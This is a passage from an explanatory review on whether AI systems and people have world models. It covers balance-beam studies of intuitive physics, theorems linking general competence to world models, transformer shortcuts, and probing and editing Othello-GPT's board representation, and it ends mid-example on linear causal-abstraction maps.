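In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler devised a set of balance-beam problems that could show which rule a person was using. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum describe the method and use it in their own experiments in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*. Blocks rest on both sides of a beam, and the participant predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The beam tips towards the side with the larger torque, which is the weight multiplied by its distance from the pivot.

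Siegler proposed that children progress through four rules. Under Rule 1, the heavier side goes down, and equal weights balance. Rule 2 adds that if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down. Under Rule 3, children consider both weight and distance, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Under Rule 4, they compare the torques.

Suppose there are three blocks at distance 2 on the left and two blocks at distance 4 on the right. The torques are 6 and 8, so the beam tips right. A child who uses Rule 1 or Rule 2 will answer "left", because the left side is heavier. A child who uses Rule 3 will guess, and one who uses Rule 4 will answer correctly. This is a conflict-distance problem, meaning that weight and distance favour different sides and the side with the greater distance goes down. Siegler used six types of problem in all:

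| Type of problem | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and distances | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the weights differ | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the distances differ | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | Right | Right | Guess | Right |
| Conflict, more distant side goes down | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |
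| Conflict, beam balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |

A child who moves from Rule 2 to Rule 3 understands more about balance but does worse on conflict problems where the heavier side goes down. This can be seen in the pattern of errors but not in a total score.

The method can only distinguish between rules that predict different answers to the problems used. Some researchers have proposed that people add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. In the example above, the sums are 5 and 6, so this rule also gives the right answer. Three blocks at distance 3 against one block at distance 6 would be a better test, because the torques are 9 and 6 but the sums are 6 and 7, so the two rules predict that opposite sides will fall.

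Even a perfect match does not prove that someone follows a rule. Several researchers built simple neural networks that process weight and distance continuously, yet Siegler's method classified these networks as using his rules and moving through them in the same order as children.

Psychologists therefore added stricter tests. Someone who always uses the same rule should get either all or none of the problems of a given type right, apart from slips and guesses. The size of the difference in torque should not matter either. For example, six blocks at distance 4 against five at distance 5 give torques of 24 and 25, while six at distance 1 against five at distance 6 give torques of 6 and 30. Both are conflict problems in which the more distant side goes down, so Rules 1 and 2 give the same wrong answer to both. But Ferretti and Butterfield found in 1986 that children do better when the difference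 is large, as we would expect if they run noisy simulations.

### Neither rules nor simulation alone

Smith and colleagues first ran three experiments with 98 adults. They replaced the usual diagrams with realistic pictures that had no distance marks. Some beams carried irregular shapes or a mixture of wood, brick and iron, and others rested on a wide or off-centre support.

Even when the researchers considered only the simplest beams, Siegler's method could not classify 41 of the 98 participants (42%). In earlier studies, the unclassified share was typically below 10%. In the first two experiments, only about a third of participants got either all or none of the simple distance problems right.

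The researchers then compared how well several models fitted people's answers. A model that relied only on simulation fitted worst. A model in which each person used one traditional rule, but saw weights and distances imprecisely, fitted better, though not as well as a mixture of strategies. In the best simple mixture, people first check whether the beam is symmetrical and, if it is, answer that it will balance. If it isn't, they use one of two strategies. The more common one, which accounts for 56% of judgments in the model, is to go straight to simulation. The other, at 36%, is to check whether one side is noticeably heavier, choose that side if so, and simulate otherwise. The remaining 8% are guesses. Across beams, this model's accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

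The evidence about individuals is less clear. The mixture described 73 of the 98 people better than a single rule did, but the difference was reliable for only 26 of them, and a single rule was reliably better for five. Most participants did not make enough judgments to determine which description fit them better.

The model also predicted new people's judgments well without further fitting. In a fourth experiment, 27 people judged beams that combined unusual shapes, materials and supports, and the correlation between the model's predictions and their judgments was 0.79. In a fifth, 21 adults judged simple beams with small and large differences in torque. For every type of beam that tipped, they were more accurate when the difference was larger. The mixture reproduced this trend, while the model based on traditional rules mostly did not.

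The last experiment tested whether people change strategy when a heuristic becomes less useful. Each of 47 people practised on 30 beams and saw a film of the outcome after each answer. Twenty of the beams were conflict problems in which one side went down. The heavier side went down in 16 of the 20 for one group and in four for the other. Everyone then judged the same 150 conflict problems without feedback. The first group chose the heavier side 50% of the time, and the second group 36% of the time. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 49% and 46%, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the change.

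This is the best evidence in the series for a mixture. The groups more likely differed because people learned how far they could trust the heuristic than because their simulators were biased to different degrees. Simulating with slightly wrong physics that gives weight too much importance could explain the earlier errors, but all the films showed correct physics, so it is hard to see why they would have made one group's simulator more biased than the other's.

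Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose the strategy with the best balance between accuracy and mental effort. They define a strategy's value as its probability of giving the right answer minus a penalty for the effort it requires. Since they could not measure the penalties, they tried a range of values and found that the mixture of strategies people used was close to the best one for some moderate penalties. This shows that the explanation is possible, but it is not a strong test.

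### When people switch from simulation to heuristics

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, propose that people simulate until it would take too long, then switch to a heuristic. They showed 42 students cups of marbles in 54 variations and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out.

Students overestimated small angles by about 8 degrees on average and underestimated those above roughly 65 degrees by about 10. A noisy simulation fitted the small angles well, but a weighted sum of four features (the shape of the cup, how full it was, and the shape and size of the marbles) fitted the large angles better. A model that switched from simulation to this sum at 68.2 degrees had a correlation of 0.83 with people's answers, compared with 0.77 for simulation alone and 0.73 for the sum alone.

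The switch is less certain than these figures suggest. Students answered with a slider from 0 to 135 degrees. People who tend to answer near the middle of a scale, here 67.5 degrees, will overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones without changing strategy. Li and colleagues also fitted the model to all the data instead of testing it on new cases, and they did not have people's simulation times. Timing each answer, as in the gear experiments, would be a good test. If people switch, response times should rise with the angle up to the boundary and then level off or drop.

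Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balaban and Ullman, which found that people can mentally simulate only one moving object at a time. This limit might help explain the reversed events, since people had to follow two objects at once.

People may also simplify the objects they simulate. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 178 people pressed a key when they thought a moving shape had hit a hidden one. People responded about 31 milliseconds earlier when a hollow side of the hidden shape faced the collision than when a bulging side did, although the true collision times were the same. They seem to have imagined the hollow as partly filled in. The paper also cites 2025 work suggesting that people combine simulation with more abstract reasoning, depending on the task and situation.

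### What each design can show

The table covers the main designs from the research on people, including the tower and collision studies.

| Design | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a tower's shape but change which blocks are heavy | Judgments depend on more than shape | People may use a rule that includes weight |
| Give a correct physical model imprecise input | Correct physics can produce biased answers | People may not have that model |
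| Hide one object after a collision | People can judge mass without comparing final speeds | They may give fixed weights to the speeds they see |
| Have people use a mass learned from collisions to slide a puck | People use the same estimate of mass in a new task | The estimate may be rough and the rest of the model simple |
| Time answers as the angle of rotation grows | People's method takes longer for larger movements, like a simulation | Some other step-by-step methods would also take longer |
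| Ask for an action instead of a drawing or explanation | Failure in one format does not mean that a person lacks a model | People may have one model or several separate mechanisms |
| Check whether answers to related questions are consistent | People do not run the same complete simulation for every question | They may simulate part of the scene or use heuristics |
| Choose problems on which each rule gives different errors | People whose errors do not match a rule are not using it consistently | A different process may produce the same errors |
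| Change how often a heuristic works during practice | People adjust how much they rely on it, even when their accuracy barely changes | It is unclear how they choose between strategies |

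## What good performance implies in theory

A system that relies on a heuristic will eventually meet a case where the heuristic fails. But a system that never fails does not necessarily have a world model, because it could have stored every answer in advance.

### Storing every answer

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined such a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. After each message from the judge, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins exactly like the current one and types its next sentence. The machine would pass, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.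 He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Likewise, whether a system has a world model depends partly on how it produces its answers, as the tic-tac-toe lookup table illustrates.

Nobody could build such a machine for ordinary conversation. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even for the walker on three squares, a table of the legal next moves after every legal walk becomes too large as the walks get longer. There are 1,024 legal walks of 20 moves and about 10⁹⁰ of 600 moves. A system that tracks the walker's square only has to store a number from 1 to 3.

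Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Adding a requirement that an intelligent system not need exponentially growing resources would concede his point, because that is already a condition on its internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends tests of behaviour and cites a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

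A real network has limited storage, so one that is right on a random sample of 600-move walks can't have memorised them all. Ruling out memorisation does not establish a world model, though, because the network may still use a heuristic, which also takes up little space.

### Coping with a changed environment

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which shows that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it for that claim.

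Their own theorem concerns an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then decide well without practising in the changed environment.

Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly betting whether a lamp is on. When someone sets the switch to "up", the lamp is on with a probability p that the agent knows and an examiner does not. The examiner tells the agent that the switch is up, but that with probability 1 − q someone has also forced the lamp off. The lamp is now on with probability qp, so a perfect agent bets "on" if qp is above one half and "off" if it is below. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, the examiner can infer that p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

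The examiner then repeats the procedure with the switch down. If p changes, the switch affects the lamp. If the switch and the lamp were correlated only because both depended on something else, setting the switch by hand would not change p.

Richens and Everitt prove that an examiner who knows the payoffs can use choices like these to recover every variable that influences the payoff, which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. This includes variables that the agent never observes. They assume that:

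- the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff;
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves;
- the agent decides optimally after any change that alters variables by fixed rules, without reference to other variables, and after any random mixture of such changes.

The result holds for almost all environments; the exceptions have finely tuned probabilities or payoffs. If the agent's expected payoff can fall slightly short of the maximum, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the examiner may miss weak causal links.

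The third assumption is very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. The first assumption excludes most games and robot tasks, where actions change what happens next, but they think this assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents that do act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities, and never choose at random.

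A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ on goals up to depth n if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To see how choices reveal a probability, suppose that pulling a lever turns on a green light with probability 0.7 and a red light otherwise. An examiner who does not know this probability gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a blue button and then get green at most k times in ten pulls, or press a yellow button and then get green more than k times in ten pulls. The agent can't influence the light, so it should pick the more likely option, and the button it presses reveals its choice.

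| k | Chance of at most k greens | Chance of more than k greens | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Yellow |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yellow |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

The examiner raises k until the agent switches to blue, which a perfect agent does at k = 7. The estimated probability is then (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. This estimate is rough because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at k = 70, and the range narrows to about 0.694–0.704.

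An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. With ten pulls, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The examiner can compensate by using longer goals. If P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of fifty pulls has depth 101, because each pull adds two sub-goals, returning to the lever and getting the required colour, and the first button adds one more. For P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. For P = 0.01, the error bound is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore do well without having learned much about rare events.

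### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

An agent whose goal is to get a green light on the next step only has to identify the action most likely to produce one. It will choose lever A over lever B whether their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all one-step goals place no limits on any individual probability. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

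Longer either-or goals are different because the agent must compare two outcomes, and the better option depends on how large the probability is.

### What the agent has to contain

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to work even with somewhat incompetent agents.

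However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience. The procedure had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a model the agent already has, but not that an agent built without one will acquire one.

The theorem does not depend on how the agent works, which is both its strength and its main limitation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A vast table of the best action for every goal and history would satisfy all the assumptions, and the examiner could recover accurate probabilities from it, so the theorem does not answer Block's argument.

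Good performance is stronger evidence of an internal model when the agent's storage is limited. An agent too small to store all its choices must compute them from something more compact that contains the same information about the environment. But that information need not take the form of a state and a rule for updating it.

The procedure can also miss a world model. An agent that has an accurate model of its environment but plans badly may fail to reach the goals, even though a probe of its activations might still find the model.

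A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that, like most real systems, see only part of their environment. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model. But the proofs still concern what an examiner could infer from an agent's choices, and they assume a level of competence that a high score on an ordinary benchmark does not establish.

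### Exact answers by another route

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can follow 100 moves of the walker with far fewer than the 100 layers it would need if each layer followed one move.

A state machine has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. Some work on state machines uses "shortcut" for a network that computes every state correctly on inputs of length T and whose number of layers grows more slowly than T. Unlike a heuristic, such a computational shortcut is always right on inputs of that length.

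One method combines moves before working out where the walker is. In Liu and colleagues' version of the line, a walker who tries to step off the end stays put. On three squares, R therefore takes a walker from squares 1, 2 and 3 to squares 2, 3 and 3, and L takes it to 1, 1 and 2. R followed by L takes it to 1, 2 and 2, so the network can treat the pair as a single move. It can then combine pairs into fours, fours into eights and so on, until all the moves are combined. For 100 moves, this takes seven rounds. Applying the combined move to the starting square gives the final square. This method works for every finite state machine, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, T.

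For many state machines, a fixed number of layers can compute the state after an input of any length, though longer inputs may need wider layers. Two layers are enough to track a walker's position on a line with any number of squares. The network finds the last time the walker was at an end of the line and adds up the moves since then.

An even simpler case is a light that is initially off and switches on or off with each button press. A step-by-step system would update its record of the light's state after every press. A single transformer layer can instead count all the presses at once and output "on" for odd counts and "off" for even ones, though in this construction the network has to memorise which counts are odd.

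To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 state machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. In a network trained on the line, some internal patterns matched the method of finding the last end the walker had reached.

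The networks were much less reliable outside the training distribution. On the button task, their accuracy fell when the number of presses was unusual for the training data, as we would expect if they had only memorised which common counts were odd and which were even. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each input, kept perfect accuracy in these tests, as did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out intermediate states and give more weight to recent inputs.

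A network that learns only part of an exact solution can behave as if it were using a heuristic.

### Whether an exact shortcut is a world model

Whether good performance implies a world model depends on how "world model" is defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists even video generators among the systems now called world models. The table applies three possible criteria to systems whose outputs are exactly correct for all inputs up to some length.

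| System | Could an examiner recover the rules from its answers? | Does it represent the state and how it changes? | Does it follow the state step by step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all histories | Yes | No | No |
| Network that combines moves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network that counts presses | Yes | Partly | No |
| Network that updates a state after each input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network that combines moves has a world model in the sense used here, because it represents how each stretch of moves changes the walker's square and uses this to work out where the walker is. It never runs the walk forward one move at a time, so it does not perform a mental simulation, but a world model does not require one.

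The network that counts presses is a borderline case. The count is enough to tell whether the light is on, but the network looks up the answer in a memorised list. If the list covers only the counts that were common in training, the network has at best a local model, which fails on other counts.

These differences also affect what an experimenter should look for inside a network. Halfway through its computation, a network that combines moves may represent only the effect of the last few moves, not the walker's current square. A probe for the square would fail at that layer, even though the network later computes the square correctly.

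## Reading and editing the board state inside game-playing models

Othello is a useful test case for world models because a list of its moves does not directly show what the board looks like. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so finding the legal moves requires working out who currently owns each square.

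Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or D3, and learned to predict the next one without any description of the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

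To test whether the network was just recalling games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so memorised games can't explain its success, though heuristics still could.

### How researchers train and check a probe

To build a probe for one square, researchers run the network on many unfinished games. For each game, they record the activations at one layer (512 numbers in Othello-GPT) and note whether the square is empty, black or white. They train the probe to predict this label from the numbers, then test it on examples they held back. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine the numbers in more complicated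 ways.

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network has learned, so researchers compare it with a control. One standard control uses arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed it for probes that read grammatical categories from language models. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, such a probe could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps throughout the text, and the researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success is due to the probe. The probe's selectivity is:

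selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A hypothetical probe that gets 97% of the real labels and 92% of the random ones right has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence. A probe that scored 96% and 70% would be much more informative. Hewitt and Liang found that in part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

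The other standard control is a probe trained on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still contain a scrambled record of the input. Li and colleagues used this control for Othello, and the table shows the error rate at the best layer in each case. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on championship games | Network trained on random games |
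|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe did far better. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the nonlinear probe's result was unimpressive, because a powerful probe could have worked out the board from a stored list of moves. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out, because a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

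### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board to choose its moves, researchers also need to intervene.

Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on B4, a white disc on C4 and D4 empty. Black can play D4 because the new disc would trap the white one. If C4 were black, D4 would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. A network that uses its record of C4 should therefore stop predicting D4 when researchers change that record from white to black, even though its input moves stay the same.

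Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also use activations from earlier moves and partly undo the change. For an altered board with eight legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions and counted both the legal moves missing from the predictions and the predicted moves that were illegal.

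In 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in a legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network must be able to compute legal moves from the contents of individual squares.

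### A simpler code: "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work very well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. The best linear probe was right for 99.6% of squares with these labels, but only 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

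A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

c = s × t

No weighted sum of s and t can do this, because it would need one value when s and t are equal and another when they differ. The sum as + bt takes the same value for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) only if a + b = 0, and the same value for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) only if a = b. Both weights would then have to be zero, which makes the sum always zero. A network that stores s and t can therefore record the board perfectly even though a linear probe for colour cannot read it.

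This result largely answers Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too weak to compute the board from a list of moves. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's score could come from simple facts about the input. In Othello, a predictor that knows who placed each disc, but ignores every later colour change, already gets about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for colour does worse than that, at 74% in Garg's analysis, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. To put scores on a common scale, Garg calculates:

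share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from predicting the board with the simple facts, and the ceiling is the best possible score, which is 1 because the moves completely determine the board. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99, which closes 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling (calculated from unrounded scores). The activations therefore contain the effects of the colour changes, which are the hardest part of the state to compute.

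Some well-known claims about language models are less well supported by this measure. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier using only which word sequences appeared in the conversation reached 92–98%. Probes for whether a statement is true did better. After training on comparisons of numbers, they were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier based on wording was no better than chance.

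The linear code also makes interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction from the probe, and α sets the size of the change. Changing the activations this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

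### A board computed by many local rules

These results don't explain how the network computes the board. It has only eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

For example, one neuron in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, because the new disc on A4 may have trapped the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owns those discs, so it sometimes shifts a square the wrong way. The network then takes longer to reach the correct board, because other rules in later layers have to outweigh the mistake.

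Rules of this kind also help predict moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a row of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end. For about 75% of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected a small group of patterns for the same move. Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful cue because corners are hardly ever legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm, but they thought it probably does not.

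In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. Short sets of if-then rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. They then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. This shows that the neurons matter for the patterns they detect, but in most cases the network still gave the move a fair probability, so it must have other ways of finding it.

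Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may predict these moves without the board by using a simpler cue, since most empty squares near the end are likely to be legal. Yet editing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods at once.

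A board representation can be real and affect the network's predictions even if heuristics produce it. For example, a network could track the walker on three squares with rules such as "two R's in a row mean square 3". It would add up the evidence from many such rules, store the most likely square, and use that square to list the legal moves. A probe would find the stored square, and changing it would change the moves the network lists. But on an unusual walk, the rules might point to the wrong square, which would make the list wrong too. These rules differ from an ordinary shortcut because they produce the state first, rather than going straight to the final answer.

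Probes and edits do not show how widely a model's board representation works. Mitchell doubts that Othello-GPT's board representation is abstract, since a set of rules for particular squares would not carry over to a 10×10 board. Transfer tests, which train a game-playing model on a related task, address this question more directly.

Some commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that any fast parallel computation can look like a bag of local rules. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers consists of many small logical checks, none of which looks like an algorithm for addition. They also pointed out that a transformer can't use its finished record of an earlier board to compute the current one, so it has to work with partial results. One commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. The network may be running a general algorithm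 in parallel if the same few rules recur for every square and direction, but "heuristics" is the better word if the rules have gaps and exceptions. The detectors found so far cover most but not all patterns, so the question remains open.

### Other Othello models and chess

Researchers have since found similar representations in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on games with different rules. Linear probes could still read the board for each version, though less accurately than in networks trained on one game. The original result was therefore not specific to one network, but these findings provide little evidence about how a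 network computes the board.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how Othello-GPT represents the rules for changing the board state, rather than the state itself. They found that linear probes on the model's activations can tell legal from illegal moves. The probes can also distinguish between illegal moves that are on an occupied square, trap none of the opponent's discs, or are played out of turn. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on these representations, so we don't know whether the network uses them to avoid illegal moves. Its top choice is almost always legal, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of the game.

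In 2021, before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal and colleagues showed that language models trained on lists of chess moves learn to predict legal moves and appear to track the board. Cao and colleagues describe later studies in which researchers read the board state from such models' activations and changed the models' next move by editing it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. They found that Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. This is better evidence of a model of how the board changes than finding the current board in its activations would be, because Leela receives the current board as input but not the future moves.

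### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Editing a square tests whether the network uses one piece of information. Causal abstraction is stricter and tests a hypothesis about the whole computation. Researchers write down an algorithm with its intermediate variables and identify the activations they think hold each variable. They then run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

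*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Same | Same | Yes |
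| Input 2 | Different | Different | Yes |
| Input 1 with the first-pair result from input 2 | Different | Same | No |

Both original answers are "yes", but the algorithm gives "no" after the swap. If the copied activations held only the network's final answer, the swap would replace one "yes" with another and the output would not change. A "no" from the network is therefore good evidence for the proposed intermediate step. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

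The variable is hard to find because networks rarely store one in a neat group of neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns the activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of the new numbers and use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations. They adjust φ until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. In a network trained on the two-pair task, no group of individual neurons worked, but a simple rotation of the activations did.

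### Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this test is uninformative if φ can be any reversible function, because almost any network then matches almost any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

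In the proof, if every input has its own activations, an unrestricted map can use them to identify both inputs. It can then look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and output activations that make the network produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network, as an overly powerful probe can.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm matched the models almost perfectly, even those with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps were more informative because their success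 rose during training roughly in step with the model's.

One reply is to accept the theorem but ask more of an explanation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that passes the swap test, however strange the map. They compare the theorem to those of Conant and Ashby and of Richens and Everitt, which also leave open how the system represents anything. But they argue that a useful explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. A variable that the network really uses should still work on those inputs, but there is no reason to expect this of a map that looks up answers.

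Some evidence supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names that had not appeared in its training data, the match was poor. Ordinary test sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem, so new test cases have to differ from the training data in a way that exposes such failures. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on variants of a task.

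Another reply is to allow only linear maps, because the theorem depends on very flexible ones. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a language model stores a noun's gender as a number g, which has no effect on its output, and stores whether the noun is singular or plural as another number n. The model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. Say "the man" has g = −2 and n = −1, while "the woman" has g = 2 and n = −1. Both are singular, so the model correctly writes "is" after either.

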